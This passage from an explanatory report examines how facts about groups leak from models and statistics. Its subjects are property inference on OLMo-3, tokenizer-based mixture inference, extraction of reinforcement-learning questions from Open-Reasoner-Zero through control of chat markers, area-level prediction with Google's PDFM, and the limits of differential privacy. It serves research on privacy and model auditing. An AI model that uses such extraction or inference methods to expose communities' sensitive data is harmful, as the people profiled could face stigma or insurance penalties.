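Fine-tuning data are a small addition to the text that a model learns from in pretraining, its original large-scale training. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the make-up of the pretraining text. They sampled text from open models and used a classifier to sort it into categories such as web pages, code and books. They then measured how often the classifier confused one category with another, and solved for the mixture that would produce the observed results. The contractor in the earlier example used the same method to recover the figure of 600 patients from 1,740 flags.

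For OLMo-3, a recent open model, they estimated that 75.4% of the data came from the web and 3.4% from books. The true figures were 76.9% and 12.6%. Overall, their estimate overlapped with the true mixture by 86.4%. They would have done slightly better by assuming that the developers had reused the published mixture for an earlier model, OLMo-1B, which overlaps with OLMo-3's by 87.6%.

A controlled experiment by Luo and colleagues is more convincing. They trained versions of GPT-2, an older model, on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the text was toxic, and estimated the shares at 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%. The estimates were 2 to 3 points too high but rose with the true share. But toxic text is easy to recognise. When the researchers tried to separate two collections of similar web pages, the overlap for one model fell from 95% to 42%. A community whose members write like everyone else would be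 hard to identify this way. Luo and colleagues also warn that the extensive further training most chatbots receive may distort the estimates.

A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can reveal the share of each language in the text used to build it, without any queries to the model. Tokenizers are often built by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pairs were common. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimated from this order that 48% of the text used to build Llama 3's tokenizer was not in English.

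#### Reasoning models

No published study appears to have tested property inference on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step, often with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and does not directly train the model to write the questions, so it might hide the mix of questions, as answer-only training does.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning does not reliably hide the questions used in training. They gave Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reasoning model, only the text that normally comes before a user's question. The model then wrote questions, some of which matched its reinforcement-learning data word for word. Training had made the model about a million times more likely to produce some of these training questions. The attack requires control over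 the markers that separate a user's text from the model's, which companies do not normally give users of closed models.

Later training may also expose what a model learned earlier. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on unrelated facts made it easier to extract personal information that Qwen3-8B had memorised.

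Neither study measured a group's share, and recovering some training examples is not enough to estimate one. In a similar test on OLMo 2, Barbero and colleagues found that the model had memorised some examples much better than others, especially examples with many near-copies in the data. If a few patients had written to the clinic's chatbot dozens of times, their messages could dominate the recovered text, and counting the recovered messages would then give the wrong share for the community.

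## What can models trained on whole populations say about named communities?

In most of the tests so far, a group's secret leaked from a model trained on the group's own records. The clinic could avoid that by never sharing its model. But developers now train models on data about much of a country's population, such as web searches or hospital records, partly to estimate facts about groups. These models might produce a figure for the clinic's community even if the clinic shared nothing.

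### How area-level prediction works

Area-level prediction fills gaps in local statistics. An analyst who knows the true figure for some areas, and has other information about every area, works out how the figure relates to that information and uses the relationship to estimate the missing figures.

Suppose the clinic's community fills one of a region's 100 postal codes, and contaminated water causes the condition. A health agency has measured the condition in 80 of the other postal codes. A search company knows how often residents of all 100 search for water filters. Where they make 6 such searches per 10,000, about 4% of residents have the condition, and where they make 14, about 8% do. The analyst fits a line to the 80 known areas:

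share with the condition = 1% + 0.5% × (filter searches per 10,000).

Residents of the community's postal code make 22 filter searches per 10,000, so the estimate is 1% + 11% = 12%.

The relationship used in this calculation came from patients elsewhere, and the community contributed only its searches, which do not mention the condition. The calculation used none of the clinic's records. If one resident stopped searching for filters, the result would barely change.

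Public health researchers use similar methods because few surveys are large enough to cover every area. To map measles vaccination among young children in the US, one team surveyed 22,062 parents in 3,109 counties, according to CIDRAP's *New US map of MMR vaccine uptake reveals considerable gaps*. That is about seven parents per county. If 80% of a county's children have had the vaccine, an estimate from seven answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The team therefore used small-area methods, which combine each area's few answers with information from other areas. They found low uptake in large parts of the country while measles cases were surging.

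That is useful because a health department can send vaccinators to the counties that most need them, though it would take a follow-up study to show whether vaccination then rises. But anyone can also type in a ZIP code and see an estimate of how many people there have had the vaccine, according to ABC News' *New map shows how to spot the measles risk level*. Outsiders could then blame the residents of a high-risk area for an outbreak, even though most of them never took part in the survey.

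### Google's population model

Google's Population Dynamics Foundation Model (PDFM) makes area-level predictions for most of the United States, using thousands of pieces of information about each area. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (Agarwal, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which include how often residents of each postal code made 1,000 common searches in July 2022, how many places of each of 1,192 kinds Google Maps lists there, how busy those places are, and the local weather and air quality.

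A graph neural network compresses all this into 330 numbers for each postal code and county, using data from that place and the places linked to it. Two places are linked if they lie within 100 miles of each other or if their residents make similar searches. The network learns to reconstruct the original data from these numbers, so training it requires no health statistics. An analyst who has statistics for some areas can then fit a simple model that predicts them from the 330 numbers, and apply that model everywhere else.

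Agarwal and colleagues tested PDFM on 27 measures, 21 of which were about health, such as diabetes, smoking, binge drinking and poor mental health. In one test they hid the figures for 20% of counties, and in another the figures for 20% of states. In the hardest test, they gave the model only county-wide figures and had it predict the differences between postal codes within each county. They compared PDFM with three other methods. One averages the figures for known areas, giving more weight to those nearby, and the others use satellite images or geotagged photos. The table gives the average scores for the 21 health measures.

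| Test | Nearby areas | Satellite images | Photos | PDFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some counties hidden (R²) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Some states hidden (R²) | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Differences within a county (correlation) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The score in the first two rows is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

R² equals 1 if every estimate is right and 0 if the estimates are no better than giving every area the average. Suppose the share of people with some condition has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across areas. An R² of 0.73 then means a typical error of √(1 − 0.73) × 3 ≈ 1.6 points. Estimating from nearby areas, with an R² of 0.37, gives a typical error of 2.4 points.

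The within-county test is the closest to the clinic's situation, since an outsider may already know the county's figure and want to find which neighbourhood accounts for it. PDFM's correlation of 0.46 means its estimates explain roughly a fifth of the variation between postal codes in the same county. The part of PDFM that encodes searches scored 0.45 on its own, so nearly all of this local information comes from what residents look up.

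The paper also reports an average R² of 0.83 across all 27 measures when some counties are hidden. That figure appears to be an average of seven values, with the 21 health measures combined into one. If every measure is weighted equally, the average is about 0.76.

Google took several steps to protect individuals. It used no search data from places with fewer than 1,000 residents or an area under 3 square kilometres, and it discarded the text of the searches before the analysis. Even the least common of the 1,000 searches appeared in more than 700 postal codes. These steps would keep searches for a rare drug out of the data, but perhaps not searches for water filters. The data still covers more than 95% of Americans, and a community of several thousand people that fills its own postal code is large enough to be included.

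Academic and non-commercial researchers can apply to Google for the 330 numbers. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) later extended the model to 17 countries and produced separate numbers for each month over two years. Because the numbers are comparable across countries, an analyst can fit a model to US statistics and apply it in Brazil or the UK. Someone else could therefore estimate a statistic that a government had decided not to collect about its own regions.

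Bell and colleagues also connected the model to an agent that runs on Gemini, Google's language model. A user can ask a question in ordinary language, and the agent can train a new model to predict the answer. The clinic's insurer would no longer need a statistician, but it would still need true figures for some areas to train the new model.

### What the accuracy tests leave out

The health figures that PDFM had to match were estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which produced them with a model that uses census data. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The test therefore measures how well PDFM agrees with the CDC's model, which matters most for unusual communities. If the CDC's model put the clinic's community at 4% because its residents are of typical age and income, and PDFM correctly estimated 12%, the test would count PDFM's answer as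 an error of 8 percentage points.

The CDC had also published all of these figures, so a correct estimate revealed nothing new. A test of leakage would need a baseline built from public information, but none of the three methods Google compared with PDFM uses census tables of age, income or ethnicity. Such tables might predict the CDC's figures very well, since the CDC's own method relies on census data. The published scores therefore do not measure how much PDFM adds to what an outsider could already look up.

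An average score can also hide large errors in the places where the information is most sensitive. These predictions tend to fall between the true value and the overall average. Suppose 4% of people in a typical area have the condition and the predictions are well calibrated, so that areas with an estimate of 8% have a true share of 8% on average. With an R² of 0.73, areas whose true share is 12% would get an average estimate of about 4 + 0.73 × 8 = 9.8%. With an R² of 0.58, they would get about 8.6%. An insurer would learn that the community was well above average but would underestimate the gap.

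Accuracy can also vary from place to place. The title of *Geospatial foundation-model embeddings improve population estimation unevenly across space and scale* (2026) summarizes its finding, which concerns estimates of how many people live in an area, not how many are ill.

The choice of measures limits what the tests can show about stigma. Google used every 2022 CDC health measure available by postal code in a public database. The list includes binge drinking and poor mental health, which are sensitive, but nothing on HIV, drug addiction or abortion. A model that estimates diabetes well may not estimate HIV well, because HIV may be concentrated in a small part of an area's population and have less effect on its common searches. Accuracy scores also do not show whether residents would have wanted anyone to estimate these things.

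### Local statistics from language models

Language models can make similar estimates without Google's search data. *GeoLLM* (2023) uses what they have learned about places from ordinary text. The researchers described each location in a prompt, adding information about its surroundings from OpenStreetMap, a free public map. They fine-tuned models on locations with known values, then had the models estimate the values for other locations. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the measures included population density, income and home value.

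The method's r², the square of the correlation between estimates and true values, was 70% higher than that of standard methods such as averaging the most similar known places. This gain is relative, so if a standard method scored 0.40, the language model would score 0.68. The method also did better than methods that use satellite images.

GPT-3.5 performed 19% better than Llama 2 and 51% better than RoBERTa, a smaller and older model. The researchers suggest that accuracy rises with model and training data size. All three models are now far behind the best ones, so the 2023 results may understate what an outsider could do today. Llama 2's parameters can be downloaded, so repeating the experiment with it doesn't require applying to Google.

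These results concern wealth and population density, which many people write about and which often show on a map. A language model may contain much less information about a disease that a community keeps private. That information may come from public text, in which case the model's estimate would mainly save an outsider the trouble of looking it up. The case is harder when no document contains the estimate and the model produces it by combining information about similar places.

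### The ecological fallacy

Area-level models make estimates for places, but the members of a named community are rarely the same people as the residents of one area. An outsider who wants a figure for the community has to infer it from the figures for areas where some of its members live. This risks the ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that an area's average describes its residents.

In its simplest form, the error is to assume that a resident of a 12% area probably has the condition. A less obvious form concerns groups within an area. Suppose members of the community make up 10% of one district, where 4.8% of residents have the condition, and 50% of another, where 8% do. An analyst might conclude that 12% of members and 4% of everyone else have it, because the totals then come out right:

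- First district: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%
- Second district: 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%

But the totals are also consistent with membership making no difference. Perhaps the second district has older water pipes, and everyone there, member or not, has an 8% chance of having the condition. In that case the 12% figure is wrong, and an insurer that charged members more would be penalising people who are no more likely to be ill than their neighbours.

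Both explanations fit the district totals perfectly, so better area-level estimates cannot show which is right. The analyst needs records that show both who belongs to the community and who is ill. The clinic has such records, but a model like PDFM may be unable to supply that information.

The fallacy protects people less when outsiders judge them by address. An insurer that raises premiums for everyone in the second district uses only the area's average, so it doesn't need to know whether the cause is membership or pipes.

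### Models of individual medical histories

Models trained on individual health records avoid part of this problem because they link each person's traits to that same person's illnesses. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes Delphi-2M, a model that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's past illnesses. Its developers adapted the design of GPT language models to predict the next disease in a medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word.

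The developers trained the model on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, and then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. It was about as accurate as existing models for single diseases. It can also generate artificial future histories, which the developers use to estimate the burden of disease for up to 20 years.

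Although Delphi-2M makes predictions for individuals, anyone who has the medical histories of a group can add them up. Suppose a model of this kind gives 1,000 of the clinic's 5,000 patients a 30% chance of developing a condition and gives the other 4,000 a 7.5% chance. The expected number of cases is 300 + 300 = 600, or 12%. If the risks are correct and one patient's illness does not affect another's, the actual number will typically differ from 600 by only about 22, since

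√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 4,000 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 22.

The forecast for the group is therefore accurate to about half a percentage point.

However, the predicted risks may be wrong for this community. If few UK Biobank participants drank contaminated water, the model will underestimate the danger to each patient, and adding up 5,000 predictions will not cancel the error. Delphi-2M's developers report that it learned biases from its training data. The Danish test shows that the model works for another country as a whole, which is weaker evidence that it works for a small community with an unusual cause of illness.

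#### Foresight

Foresight was meant to reduce this kind of gap by learning from nearly everyone in England. An earlier version, described in *Foresight* (2022), turned the text of hospital records into coded medical events and forecast the next events. For the national version, researchers at University College London and King's College London used records of about 57 million people from November 2018 to December 2023. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and medications, while a researcher's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), report about 8 billion events.

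The lead researcher, Chris Tomlinson, argued that national data would represent "minority groups and rare diseases, which are often excluded from research", according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*. This is a strong argument for training models on national data, since a model trained on few members of a minority may work poorly for them. But the same coverage would make it easier to estimate how common a stigmatised condition is in that minority.

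A model trained on most of a population also creates a testing problem, because its users will mostly apply it to people whose records it was trained on. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) examined this using four large datasets of electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and health records. When a patient's old records were in the training data, the model's later predictions for that patient shifted towards the old diagnosis. For patients whose health had not changed, this made the model look more accurate than it was.

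The study measured the effect on individuals. If the effect also holds across a community, adding up the predictions for its members would partly recover their past diagnoses, and the total would be closer to a leak of the training data than to a forecast.

The scheduling company could not run such a test on Foresight because the records and the trained model stay inside NHS England's secure computing environment, where only approved researchers can use them. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing resources, but NHS England says neither company can access the data, the model or its outputs.

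### The dispute over Foresight

GPs had supplied some of the records for research on Covid-19, and their representatives said they had not known that anyone was using them to train an AI model. In June 2025 the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

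NHS England defended its "strict governance and controls", and its case study describes rigorous approval processes involving members of the public. medConfidential (2025), which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, complained to the ICO that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it made the decision.

Much of what is public about the outcome comes from medConfidential, which is openly hostile to the project. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO held NHS England responsible for the data and accepted that Foresight was a Covid project, but found that the researchers had not followed NHS England's rules. The ICO has withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight (see the entry for ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025).

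The researchers described their work in an August 2026 preprint. According to medConfidential's quotations from it, they had trained several versions of the model and calculated some measures of their performance before the pause, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how accurate Foresight is, overall or for the minorities whose inclusion was a reason for building it. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the project is still paused and the researchers have not submitted it for new approval.

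The rules on the GP records have since changed. A government direction issued in February 2026 requires NHS England to share these records for health research beyond Covid-19, under certain conditions (NHS England, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*, 2026). The title refers to "consented research", so the change may not cover a model trained on the records of people who were never asked for consent.

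The doctors objected over permission to use patients' records, and resolving that would not stop Foresight from revealing facts about groups. If the project resumes, NHS England will check results before they leave the secure environment. Such checks usually look for figures that describe so few people that individuals might be recognised. A finding that 12% of a community of 5,000 has a stigmatised condition describes 600 people, so it could pass.

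## Why does differential privacy not hide facts about groups?

An output check that looks for small numbers would allow the 12%, because 600 is a large number. Differential privacy, which Georg Kaissis recommends for medical models, protects individual patients much better, but it would also allow the 12%, as its inventors intended.

*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains why withholding small counts is not enough to protect even individuals. Someone who knows that Ana is a patient could ask the clinic how many patients have the condition, then how many patients other than Ana have it. If the answers are 600 and 599, Ana has the condition, although each answer describes hundreds of people. Adding random noise to each answer prevents this, because a difference of one could then be due to the noise.

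### The definition

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, states the requirement as an inequality. A randomised procedure K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

For the clinic, D could be all 5,000 records and D′ the same records without Ana's. K is whatever the clinic does with the records to produce what it releases, such as counting patients or training a model. S is any set of outputs, for example every model that would lead an insurer to turn Ana down. The probabilities come only from the noise in K, since the records are fixed.

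Epsilon (ε) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1, neither can be more than 1.11 times the other, and at ε = 1 the limit is 2.72. At ε = 0 they would have to be equal, so the output could not depend on the records.

Suppose an outsider knows every other patient's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's is in the files. After seeing an output with ε = 1, the outsider can be at most 73% sure that it is, since 2.72/(1 + 2.72) = 0.73.

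For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*. The probability density of a noise value x is

p(x) = (1/2b) exp(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε,

where Δ is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1.

If Ana has the condition, the true count is 600 with her record and 599 without it. At ε = 1, the published count is 600 or more half the time with her record and 18.4% of the time without it, because the noise then has to be at least 1. The ratio of 50 to 18.4 is 2.72, which equals the limit.

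The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × b, or about 1.4 people, which is 0.03% of the 5,000 patients. The clinic might publish a count of 601.3 or 598.9, and both give a rate of 12.0%. If that rate were used as an estimate for a much larger community, sampling error would be about 16 times as large as the noise, even if the patients were a random sample of that community.

### Protection for many people at once

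The guarantee covers one record at a time, but it also implies a weaker guarantee for several. The clinic can turn a dataset in which Ana's whole household has the condition into one in which nobody there does by changing one record at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by at most exp(ε), so k changes can multiply it by at most exp(kε), which makes the protection for k people k times weaker, measured in epsilon. This property is called group privacy, but it is unrelated to the philosophers' debate about group rights.

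With k = 600 and ε = 1, the limit is exp(600), a number with 261 digits, so the group has effectively no protection. To hide all 600 patients together with a total epsilon of 1, the clinic would have to set each person's epsilon at 1/600. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 849 people, or 17 percentage points. The published count would be below zero 18% of the time and would be too inaccurate to use for deciding how much medicine to order.

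The clinic could try to hide a smaller difference. The table shows how much noise a count needs to hide differences of various sizes at a total epsilon of 1.

| What the clinic wants to hide | Records that differ | Epsilon per person | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Ana has the condition | 1 | 1 | 1.4 people (0.03 points) |
| Whether a household of ten has it | 10 | 1/10 | 14 people (0.3 points) |
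| Whether the share is 12% or the regional 10% | 100 | 1/100 | 141 people (2.8 points) |
| Whether 600 patients have it or none do | 600 | 1/600 | 849 people (17 points) |

Noise of 2.8 points would make the published count less accurate than the regional figure, which is off by 2 points. But the clinic would have to add noise on that scale to everything else it released from the records, including answers unrelated to the condition. Pufferfish privacy, which generalises differential privacy by letting the data holder state which secrets must be hidden, can be more selective.

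Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, point out that guarantees for k people are meaningful only when k is small compared with the dataset. They treat the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each trait. Differential privacy ensures that changing any one row leaves the result about the same. Hiding the 12% would require the result to stay about the same even after changing the whole diagnosis column, which means changing one entry in every row.

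### What happened when researchers trained models privately

Noise could in principle do more damage to the subtle patterns a tester looks for in a trained model than to a simple count. Suri and colleagues checked this with DP-SGD, the usual way to train a model with differential privacy. At each training step, the algorithm calculates how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, combines the changes and adds noise. The noise is large enough to hide the effect of any one record. But if 600 records would change the parameters in the same way, their combined effect can be up to 600 times as large as one record's, and the algorithm adds no extra noise to hide it.

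The models predicted income from census records, and the secret was the share of women. The tester tried to tell a share of 50% from ten other shares using the KL test, which compares the target model's predictions with those of shadow models. The researchers trained target models at ε = 1.0 and at the much stricter ε = 0.12. Their version of the guarantee also allows, roughly speaking, about a 1 in 200,000 chance that the limit fails.

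The tester first trained shadow models without noise, then with the same noise as the target. The table gives the test's average accuracy, with the leaked-sample equivalent in brackets.

| Training of the target model | Accuracy at predicting income | KL test, ordinary shadow models | KL test, matching shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 77.9% | 82.5% (4.2) | same |
| ε = 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% (0.6) | 86.4% (2.9) |
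| ε = 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% (0.8) | 91.5% (4.8) |

Differentially private training seemed to help hide facts about groups until the tester used the same kind of training. The test was then more accurate than it had been on models with no privacy protection.

A tester could easily copy the training, because organisations that release differentially private models often publish the epsilon they used. Keeping epsilon secret would be a poor defence for groups, because it would fail once the method was known. Differential privacy gives individuals much stronger protection, which holds even against someone who knows exactly how the noise works.

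#### Why did the attack seem to fail at first?

Suri and colleagues suggested two explanations. The noise may have kept the models from learning the population well, so they had less to reveal. Or it may have made the target models differ arbitrarily from the tester's shadow models, which made the comparison less reliable.

The results favour the second explanation. If the models had not learned the share of women, matching shadow models should not have helped the tester find it. The models also lost only 0.9 percentage points of task accuracy at ε = 1.0 and 2.3 points at ε = 0.12. In their conclusion, though, Suri and colleagues say that noise-based defences in general protect mainly because models learn less well with them.

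They do not explain why private training should make the leak worse than no protection. One possible reason is that it limits overfitting, and overfitting shrank the leak in their other experiments. With less overfitting, models trained on the same mix of people might resemble one another more closely, which would make the mix easier to recognise. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The increase may also be less reliable than the accuracies suggest. At ε = 1.0, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.4%, but the leaked-sample equivalent fell from 4.2 to 2.9. This could happen if the tester improved on the easy comparisons but got worse on the hard ones, because the same accuracy converts to almost four times as many records when the candidates are 50% and 40% as when they are 50% and 100%.

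Stricter privacy also did not always reduce the leak. The attack's average accuracy was higher at the stricter setting of ε = 0.12 than at ε = 1.0, whichever shadow models the tester used, although a caption in the paper describes accuracy as falling when the guarantee gets stronger.

This evidence comes from one dataset, one secret and one type of model. Suri and colleagues chose the census data because they considered it the only tabular dataset with a meaningful leak, although the KL test gave similar results on the Texas hospital records. They therefore did not test private training on the hospital records, which are the data most like the clinic's. An earlier experiment by Ateniese and colleagues also found that differential privacy did not stop property inference, but the tester and the trainer shared some records, which may have made the attack easier.

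The experiment is therefore good evidence that differentially private training can fail to protect a group-level fact, but much weaker evidence that such training makes the leak worse. The failure is expected, because the definition of differential privacy does not limit what a model reveals about thousands of records together.

### "Smoking causes cancer"

The people who developed differential privacy do not consider this a defect. Dwork illustrates the point with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study harms Mary, but her premiums would have risen whether or not she took part. It also helps her, because she learns of the danger and joins a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy aims to ensure that any harm to Mary comes from the study's conclusions and not from her participation.

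Dwork and Roth argue that the study did not leak the smoker's private information, even though an insurer now knows more about his health, because the study's effect on him is the same whether or not he took part. A definition of privacy that forbade such conclusions would forbid medical research.

The argument came up again when the Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 US census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues tested how well outsiders could guess people's ethnicity from their surname and address. The method combines how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of the person's census block. On about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, the guesses were as accurate with the new, noisier data as with data from the 2010 census. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

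Ten researchers, including three of the four inventors of differential privacy, replied that this result showed the system working as intended. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), they argue that calling such a guess a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack". The guess depends on the relationship between names, places and ethnicity. If a woman moves across the country, the guess about her may change even though her ethnicity has not.

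As a defence of research, this is convincing. It works less well for the clinic, for two reasons.

The 12% may reflect only the clinic's specialist programme, in which case it isn't a scientific finding. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings give a similar example: everyone knows how common a disease is, but a hospital wants to hide how many of its own patients have it. Research would lose little if the hospital hid that number.

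The benefits of a conclusion may also go to people other than those it harms. Mary hears about the study and can act on it. But if the scheduling company quietly works out the 12% figure and sells it to an insurer, residents pay more without learning that their water might be contaminated. Dwork's argument depends on a conclusion being able to help the people it harms, which is more likely when researchers publish it.

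### Correlated records and the no-free-lunch theorem

The smoking argument treats participation as one person's choice. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala challenged the idea that limiting the effect of one record always limits what outsiders can learn about the person it describes. They proved that, without assumptions about how the data arose, no method can both release useful information and protect against every inference.

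The proof only requires the release to be useful enough that a reader can reliably tell at least two possible datasets apart. Suppose the clinic publishes a count with ε = 1, which easily distinguishes 250 cases from 600. An outsider knows that a contagious condition either reached Ana and spread to 600 patients or missed her and reached only 250, and thinks both outcomes equally likely. When the clinic publishes a count near 600, the outsider becomes almost certain that Ana is ill. One could construct a similar example for almost any secret and any useful release.

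That community is contrived. The theorem proves that some such situation exists for every useful release, but does not prove that such situations are common. For a more realistic example, suppose ten relatives live together and a contagious disease has infected either all of them or none. The clinic publishes the number of cases at their address with ε = 1. An outsider who guesses "all" when the published number is above 5 will be right 99.7% of the time. An outsider who instead knew the other nine diagnoses and was unsure only about Ana's could guess hers correctly at most 73% of the time.

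Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give an example in which two people, perhaps a couple, always travel together. A traffic service publishes how many users are at each place, with noise meant to hide one person. An outsider who knows about the two can treat them as one person counted twice, so the service needs twice as much noise to hide them.

Their survey covers several ways to set the noise when records are correlated. The simplest is to divide epsilon by k, the largest number of correlated records. For the household, epsilon falls to 0.1 and the outsider's guess is right only 70% of the time. But this method treats every correlation as perfect, so it adds far too much noise when correlations are weak.

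Another method gives each pair of records a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how strongly one depends on the other, and adds up the coefficients. If Ana's diagnosis counts as 1 and each of her nine relatives' as 0.3, the noise has to hide the equivalent of 3.7 people (1 + 9 × 0.3) instead of 10. But the data holder has to know the coefficients, and will add too much or too little noise if they are wrong.

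Weak links can still add up across a community. If everyone drinks the same contaminated water and each pair of patients has a coefficient of only 0.01, Ana's record counts as 1 + 4,999 × 0.01, or about 51 people. At ε = 1, the noise on the count would have a standard deviation of about 72 people, or 1.4 percentage points. Hiding what Ana's neighbours reveal about her would then start to make the 12% figure itself less accurate.

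Dwork's reasoning also applies to the ten relatives. If Ana withdrew her record, the number of cases at her address would be 9 or 0 instead of 10 or 0, and the outsider would reach the same conclusion. Sharing her own record therefore did her almost no harm. By that standard, the clinic has kept its promise to each of the ten.

But if all ten had withdrawn, the outsider would have learned nothing. Similarly, the 12% might stay hidden if all 5,000 of the clinic's patients refused, but not if only one did. Dwork describes the aim as keeping an adversary's power to harm "any set of people" about the same whether or not any individual takes part. That includes harm to a community, but it leaves out the comparison that matters most to the community, between outsiders having its members' records and not having them.

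### When noise hides too much

Communities also have the opposite complaint, that noise can ruin statistics they need. The noise on a count depends on epsilon, not population size, so it distorts the statistics of small places far more.

Privacy losses add up when someone publishes many statistics about the same people, so a statistical agency has to divide a total epsilon among its tables. If one table gets an epsilon of 0.1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 14 people. That is 0.3% of the clinic's 5,000 patients but 18% of the residents on a reservation of 80, where the count could easily appear as 66 or 94.

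These errors largely cancel out over many places. If a researcher adds up the populations of 100 such reservations, the total of 8,000 will typically be off by about 141 people, or 1.8%. The researcher can therefore study Native Americans as a whole quite accurately, but each tribal government still has an unreliable figure for its own land.

While the Census Bureau was preparing the 2020 census, the National Congress of American Indians, which represents tribal governments, warned that noise could distort the figures for small reservations. Governments use these figures to plan services and distribute money.

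The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its own tests showed that outsiders could identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking its records to commercial data, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). The Bureau added noise to the more detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state population totals that determine seats in Congress. Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy.

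The Bureau also altered data from earlier censuses, swapping some records between nearby households with similar characteristics in 1990, 2000 and 2010. The last redistricting data without such changes came from the 1980 census and contained much less detail about race, ethnicity and place. The Leadership Conference Education Fund (2025), a US civil-rights organisation, defends differential privacy as a proven way to protect every person and household, as federal law requires.

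In 2026 the Trump administration banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using statistical noise, including swapping and differential privacy, to protect privacy. The ban may reduce the new data available for redistricting and other purposes, according to Wang's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Census officials have conceded that it will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

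The Bureau still has to keep individual answers confidential, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes that adding noise is often the only way the Bureau can release such detailed data. For a reservation of 80 people, a count that is typically off by 14 would probably be more useful than no count, at least if the Bureau also published the size of the noise.

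## Which protections aim at group facts directly?

To hide the 12% with differential privacy, the clinic would have to add heavy noise to everything it published. Other methods are designed around the specific fact the clinic wants to hide. Some have a mathematical guarantee, mostly for published statistics and datasets. Others change the training data or the model, and researchers judge them by whether known attacks still succeed.

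### Pufferfish and attribute privacy

Pufferfish privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed, requires the data holder to specify three things. Zhang and colleagues, who adapted it to group facts, list them:

- **Secrets** are statements the data holder may want to hide, such as "12% of the patients have the condition".
- **Secret pairs** are statements that cannot both be true and that an outsider should be unable to tell apart, such as 12% and 10%.
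- **Distributions** are assumptions about how the records arose, including how strongly the condition is linked to other traits.

A procedure M then satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every secret pair (sᵢ, sⱼ), every assumed distribution θ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sᵢ, θ] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | sⱼ, θ],

where X is the dataset. Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, whereas this inequality compares datasets that differ in the secret. At ε = 1, an outsider who thought 10% and 12% equally likely could become at most 73% sure of either.

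Suppose every patient had one appointment, and the clinic wants to publish how many patients missed theirs. Patients with the condition miss 30% of appointments and others miss 10%, so the expected number is 620 if 12% of patients have the condition and 600 if 10% do. To hide this difference of 20 at ε = 1, the clinic needs noise with a standard deviation of roughly 28 patients, compared with 141 under differential privacy. If the clinic instead published the patients' average age, and age had nothing to do with the condition, it would need no noise.

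This saving depends on the assumptions. If patients with the condition really miss 50% of their appointments, the difference is 40, and the same noise gives only ε = 2. The outsider could then become 88% sure.

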